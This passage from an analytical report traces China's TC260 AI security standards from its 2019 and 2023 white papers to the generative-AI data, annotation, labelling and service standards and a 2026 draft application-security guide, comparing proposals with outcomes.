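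Sheehan and Singer were more cautious. They thought the framework was written mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, which makes it more likely to reflect real concerns than a text written for diplomacy. But it covers nearly thirty risks, and they asked which of them the Communist Party would put first. They thought the main reason for China's binding AI rules had been control over politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and that this was unlikely to change. If they are right, readers could infer more about the rules that followed from the 2023 white paper's section on ideological security than about the committee's thinking from its silence on losing control of AI.

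Controllability has since returned as a named principle. TC260's Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0, published on 19 May 2026, include "controllability and trustworthiness" among their principles, according to the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation. Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of CESI, said that AI applications were becoming more autonomous with the arrival of agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The guidelines are a reference for companies, regulators and testing bodies and create no new rules, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026).

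In July 2026 the Standardization Administration approved the drafting of a mandatory national standard on basic security requirements for agents, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026). The standard will be a good test of Sheehan and Singer's view, because agents can do harm through their actions as well as their words, and a standard that dealt only with political content would miss much of the risk.

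## Which standards did they propose, and which were written?

In 2019 TC260 acknowledged that it had no standard for the security of AI itself. It already had standards for fingerprint and iris recognition, and projects on smart homes and door locks. The door lock project dealt with threats such as forged fingerprints and attacks using a Tesla coil, but a standard for those threats doesn't help a developer find out whether someone has poisoned a model's training data. TC260 also counted three car projects under self-driving, but admitted that strictly speaking these were about vehicle electronics.

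To fill the gap, TC260 proposed a system of standards in six parts:

- Foundations: for example, shared definitions of technical terms that fit with international ones.
- Data, algorithms and models: rules to keep the labelling of training data secure and the data itself of good quality.
- Technology and systems: security requirements for the open-source software that developers use to build AI.
- Management and services: guidance on staffing and emergency response once a service is running.
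- Testing and evaluation: indicators that a tester can use to check whether an algorithm meets the security requirements.
- Products and applications: extra requirements for particular products, such as smart speakers.

TC260 wanted seven standards first: a security reference framework, dataset security, data labelling security, the trustworthiness of machine learning models, the security of open-source frameworks, a guide to application security, and requirements for companies that provide AI security services. It gave priority to pressing needs and mature applications, and wanted security incidents to drive the work. This is a practical way to use limited staff, but it delays standards for risks that have not yet caused an incident.

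TC260 also recommended a catalogue of "highly dangerous AI security risks", an early-warning mechanism for them, and standards for managing them. It did not name any risks that belonged in the catalogue, or explain who would issue a warning and what a company should do on receiving one. The State Council's 2017 plan had already called for AI security monitoring and early warning, as SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024) notes.

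### The needs of 2023

The second edition has no list of seven. 姚 and colleagues described five needs instead:

- Agreed definitions and metrics for properties such as reliability, explainability and fairness, which different documents still defined differently.
- Protection for what users type in, which might include identity numbers, details of their health or feelings, trade secrets and even state secrets.
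- Guides to protecting AI services against adversarial examples, model theft and attacks through suppliers.
- Rules for security assessment, so that a product or service would have to show a basic level of security.
- Standards for generative AI, including its training data and the people who annotate that data.

The 2023 white paper also named six standards for TC260 to finish quickly. One, on assessing the security of machine learning algorithms, was awaiting approval and, according to the paper, was expected to be China's first national standard on AI security. A security framework for AI computing platforms was out for public comment, from 15 May to 14 July according to Akin Gump's *Information Security Technology AI Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023). A third, on automated decisions that use personal information, was an approved project.

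The other three covered training data for generative AI, human annotation, and "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for technology that generates or alters content, including deepfakes. None of these appears in the paper's list of current projects, so they were probably at an earlier stage. Yao and colleagues recommended only preliminary research on metrics, user data and the protection of services.

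### What TC260 finished

The algorithm standard took effect on 1 March 2024, according to a translation company's catalogue entry (Code of China, *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms*, 2023). A later TC260 guide cites the standard by the same number.

The standards for generative AI took longer. TC260 posted a draft on training data in April 2024, which CSET later translated. On 25 April 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) issued the final text, *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), and the annotation standard, *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025).

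The computing platform standard followed on 1 August 2025, as SESEC reported. The standard on automated decisions was one of six that took effect that October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *6 cybersecurity national standards covering operational security and automated decision-making*.

| Wanted first in 2019 | Named in 2023, with its stage that May | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of machine learning models | Security assessment of machine learning algorithms (awaiting approval) | GB/T 42888-2023, recommended, in force 1 March 2024 |
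| Dataset security | Training data for generative AI (not on the project list) | GB/T 45652-2025, recommended, in force 1 November 2025 |
| Data labelling security | Human annotation for generative AI (not on the project list) | GB/T 45674-2025, recommended, in force 1 November 2025 |
| Not among the seven | AI computing platforms (out for comment) | GB/T 45958-2025, recommended, in force 1 February 2026 |
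| Not among the seven | Automated decisions using personal information (approved project) | Recommended, probably GB/T 45392-2025, in force 1 October 2025 |
| Not among the seven | Deep synthesis (not on the project list) | Still a draft in December 2024; no published standard found |
| Application security guide | Not named | Draft practice guide, January 2026 |
| Security reference framework | Not named | No published standard found |
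| Open-source framework security | Not named | No published standard found |
| Security service capabilities | Not named | No published standard found |

Two of the most important standards are missing from the table because neither white paper named them. One is SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which lists CESI first among its drafters. It is a recommended standard, but it supports the filing and registration of AI services that can influence public opinion, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). A company that wants to launch a public chatbot therefore has good reason to follow it.

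The other is GB 45438-2025, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), the only mandatory standard in this group. It sets out how to label AI-generated content and took effect on 1 September 2025.

The 2019 AI Security Standardization White Paper proposed "fundamental security requirements" for AI in general, in the foundations part of its standards system. The resulting standard, GB/T 45654, is similar but covers only generative services.

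### What the annotation standard requires

Annotation means writing sample answers for a model to learn from, or ranking alternative answers. SAMR and SAC divide it into functional annotation, which teaches a model to do a task, and safety annotation, which teaches it to answer safely.

The standard includes examples of good and bad answers. If a user asks where to download pirated software, the good answer is a refusal that cites copyright law and suggests a legal alternative, while the bad one provides links. If a user asks how to build a perpetual motion machine, the bad answer gives instructions and wishes the user success. In a functional example, someone planning a trip to Beijing asks about the city, and the bad answer fails because it recommends going to Nanjing instead, which isn't useful.

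A company that follows the standard first writes separate rules for the two kinds of annotation. It then trains its annotators, tests them and lets only those who pass do the work. One person annotates, another reviews, a third settles disagreements, and a supervisor checks samples of everyone's work. The company also records corrections, including who made the original annotation and who changed it.

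Safety examples should make up at least 3% of the annotated data, with at least 200 for each type of risk. According to the training data standard, the first four groups of the official risk list contain 29 types, so covering those alone takes at least 5,800 examples. In a dataset with fewer than about 190,000 annotated examples, that is more than the 3% minimum.

A company with 300,000 annotated examples in one batch would need 9,000 safety examples, and a reviewer would have to approve each one. If more than 450 of these (5%) then failed the safety check, the company would have to scrap the batch. It would also have to scrap a batch of functional data if a spot check found illegal or harmful content.

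These rules are less strict than they look. The standard recommends the 3% and the 200, using 宜 ("should"), and only makes the 5% limit a requirement, using 应 ("shall"). An assessor is supposed to check the share of safety examples, but passing doesn't require a minimum share.

The training data standard is also stricter about content than about attacks. SAMR and SAC tell companies not to train on any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. An assessor checks at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% of them must be free of the listed risks. Screening for data poisoning, one of the four attacks that TC260 warned of in 2019, is optional in the assessment, so a company can pass without it.

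CSET noted that a draft of the annotation standard treated censoring criticism of Communist Party rule as part of safety. In 2023, 姚 and colleagues had worried about developers teaching a model foreign values through sample answers and rankings. The annotation standard regulates that step for models in China, so it addresses their concern about ideological security more directly than a content filter would.

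### The plan of 2025 and the guide of 2026

TC260 published a draft AI Safety Standards System V1.0 in January 2025 and took comments until 21 February. The draft links standards to the risks in the committee's 2024 governance framework. SESEC described these as three types of risk within AI systems and four in their use. By then TC260 had published 12 recommended national standards on AI security and was developing six more, along with the mandatory standard on labelling. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 opens consultation on draft "Artificial Intelligence Safety Standard System (V1.0)"* lists the plan at the processing stage after the consultation.

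A version that SESEC described in December 2024 had 43 current and planned projects in five groups: general standards, supporting foundations, key technologies, security management, and products and applications. Agents appear under key technologies, and testing no longer has its own group. The 2019 system is closer to the industry-wide guidelines for AI standards that Chinese authorities issued in June 2024. According to SESEC's list, the security section of those guidelines covers all six of the 2019 subjects in nearly the same order and adds only security labelling and content identification, so the 2019 outline may have lasted better than the 2019 list of priorities.

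In January 2026 TC260's secretariat released a draft guide to AI application security. The first three drafters listed, including 姚相振, had also worked on the 2023 white paper, and CESI is again listed first among the institutions. The draft came more than six years after TC260 began a research project with almost the same title in 2019. The guide is part of a series of practice guides, not a national standard.

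The draft guide covers an application from planning to retirement. Under the TC260 scheme, an organisation grades the application on a five-level scale from low to "especially major" risk, then rates the security maturity of every company that will build or run it. Each company's rating must be at least as high as the application's risk level, and a company that falls short must improve or be replaced. This could be a useful check, but it depends on standards for grading risk and rating companies that the guide cites without reference numbers. The standard for rating companies may eventually cover some of what TC260 wanted in 2019 from its standard on security service capabilities.

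The guide is also clearer about control than either white paper. One of its principles is that humans must have final control, and it tells organisations to plan for one-click takeover, rollback to earlier versions and emergency shutdown. For machines that interact physically with people, it calls for a way to stop them by hand.

It also partly addresses a question TC260 left open in 2019, about who is liable when AI injures someone. Because responsibility is hard to establish, it encourages organisations to arrange in advance for unconditional relief for victims of serious accidents. This would help injured people sooner, but it wouldn't settle who is legally liable.

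### Did the early-warning proposal lead anywhere?

TC260's later guidance does include early warning, but in a more limited form. The January 2026 draft tells organisations to prepare monitoring, early-warning and emergency plans for their own applications, and refers them to a TC260 guide on emergency response for generative AI services. According to a LexisNexis summary, that guide has four stages: preparation, monitoring and early warning, handling the emergency, and review. Its incident types include harmful content, data security and cyberattacks.

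Under these guides, each company monitors its own service. The 2019 white paper seems to have proposed something wider, including a shared catalogue of the most dangerous technologies, products and applications. No such public catalogue seems to have followed. TC260's governance frameworks list many risks and the draft guide grades applications, but neither would alert one company to a danger that another had discovered. The 2017 plan had already asked for early warning, so little credit for the guides can go to the white paper.

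### Wish lists, regulation and industry

The table shows more follow-through on the standards proposed in 2023 than on those proposed in 2019. Of the seven standards TC260 wanted first in 2019, three have a close match, though two of those matches cover only generative AI. A fourth exists as a draft guide. The first match took about four years. Five of the six standards named in 2023 were in force by February 2026.

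Three of those five were already official projects when the 2023 paper came out, so its record as a prediction is less impressive than it looks. Nine of the paper's drafters are also named on the annotation standard, so they were to some extent announcing their own work. The broader needs were met less often. For example, no published standard seems to settle how to measure explainability or fairness across AI systems.

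New regulation probably did more than either paper to get the generative AI standards written. The government's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Article 7 requires training data to come from lawful sources and Article 8 requires clear annotation rules, and SESEC matched a TC260 standard to each. TC260 had asked for standards on datasets and labelling in 2019, but neither was on its project list in May 2023. Both were finished within the next two years. Companies and officials would have needed these standards to apply the new rules even without the white papers.

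SESEC also linked the mandatory labelling standard to Article 12 of the rules. It reported that TC260's director called for more work on generative AI standards at the committee's November 2023 meeting, in the same session where a Cyberspace Administration official presented the rules.

The papers are more likely to have influenced the standards on algorithms and computing platforms. Those projects date from 2021 and 2022, before the generative AI rules, and both fit the system TC260 outlined in 2019. But the only evidence of influence is their timing and subject, and the same experts might have proposed them without the papers.

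The other common doubt is about who writes the standards. Of the 41 institutions that drafted the annotation standard, 28 are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and SenseTime. Companies also make up 19 of the 28 that drafted the training data standard. Neither list includes a consumer organisation. There is good reason to involve companies, because they know how annotation works in practice, but they also have an interest in keeping the rules cheap to follow.

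The check for poisoned data is optional, as one would expect if companies had kept costs down. The rule about scrapping whole batches does not fit that explanation. A research institute of the police ministry and the national internet emergency centre helped to draft both standards, but the lists of drafters do not show who argued for which clause. The lenient parts mostly concern technical security and the strict parts mostly concern content, which fits the state's priorities as well as the companies' interest in low costs.

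CSET found that the final version of the standard for generative AI services had much more detail on good practice than an earlier draft, which is some evidence that industry did not weaken it. But CSET doubted that the stricter measures could be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.
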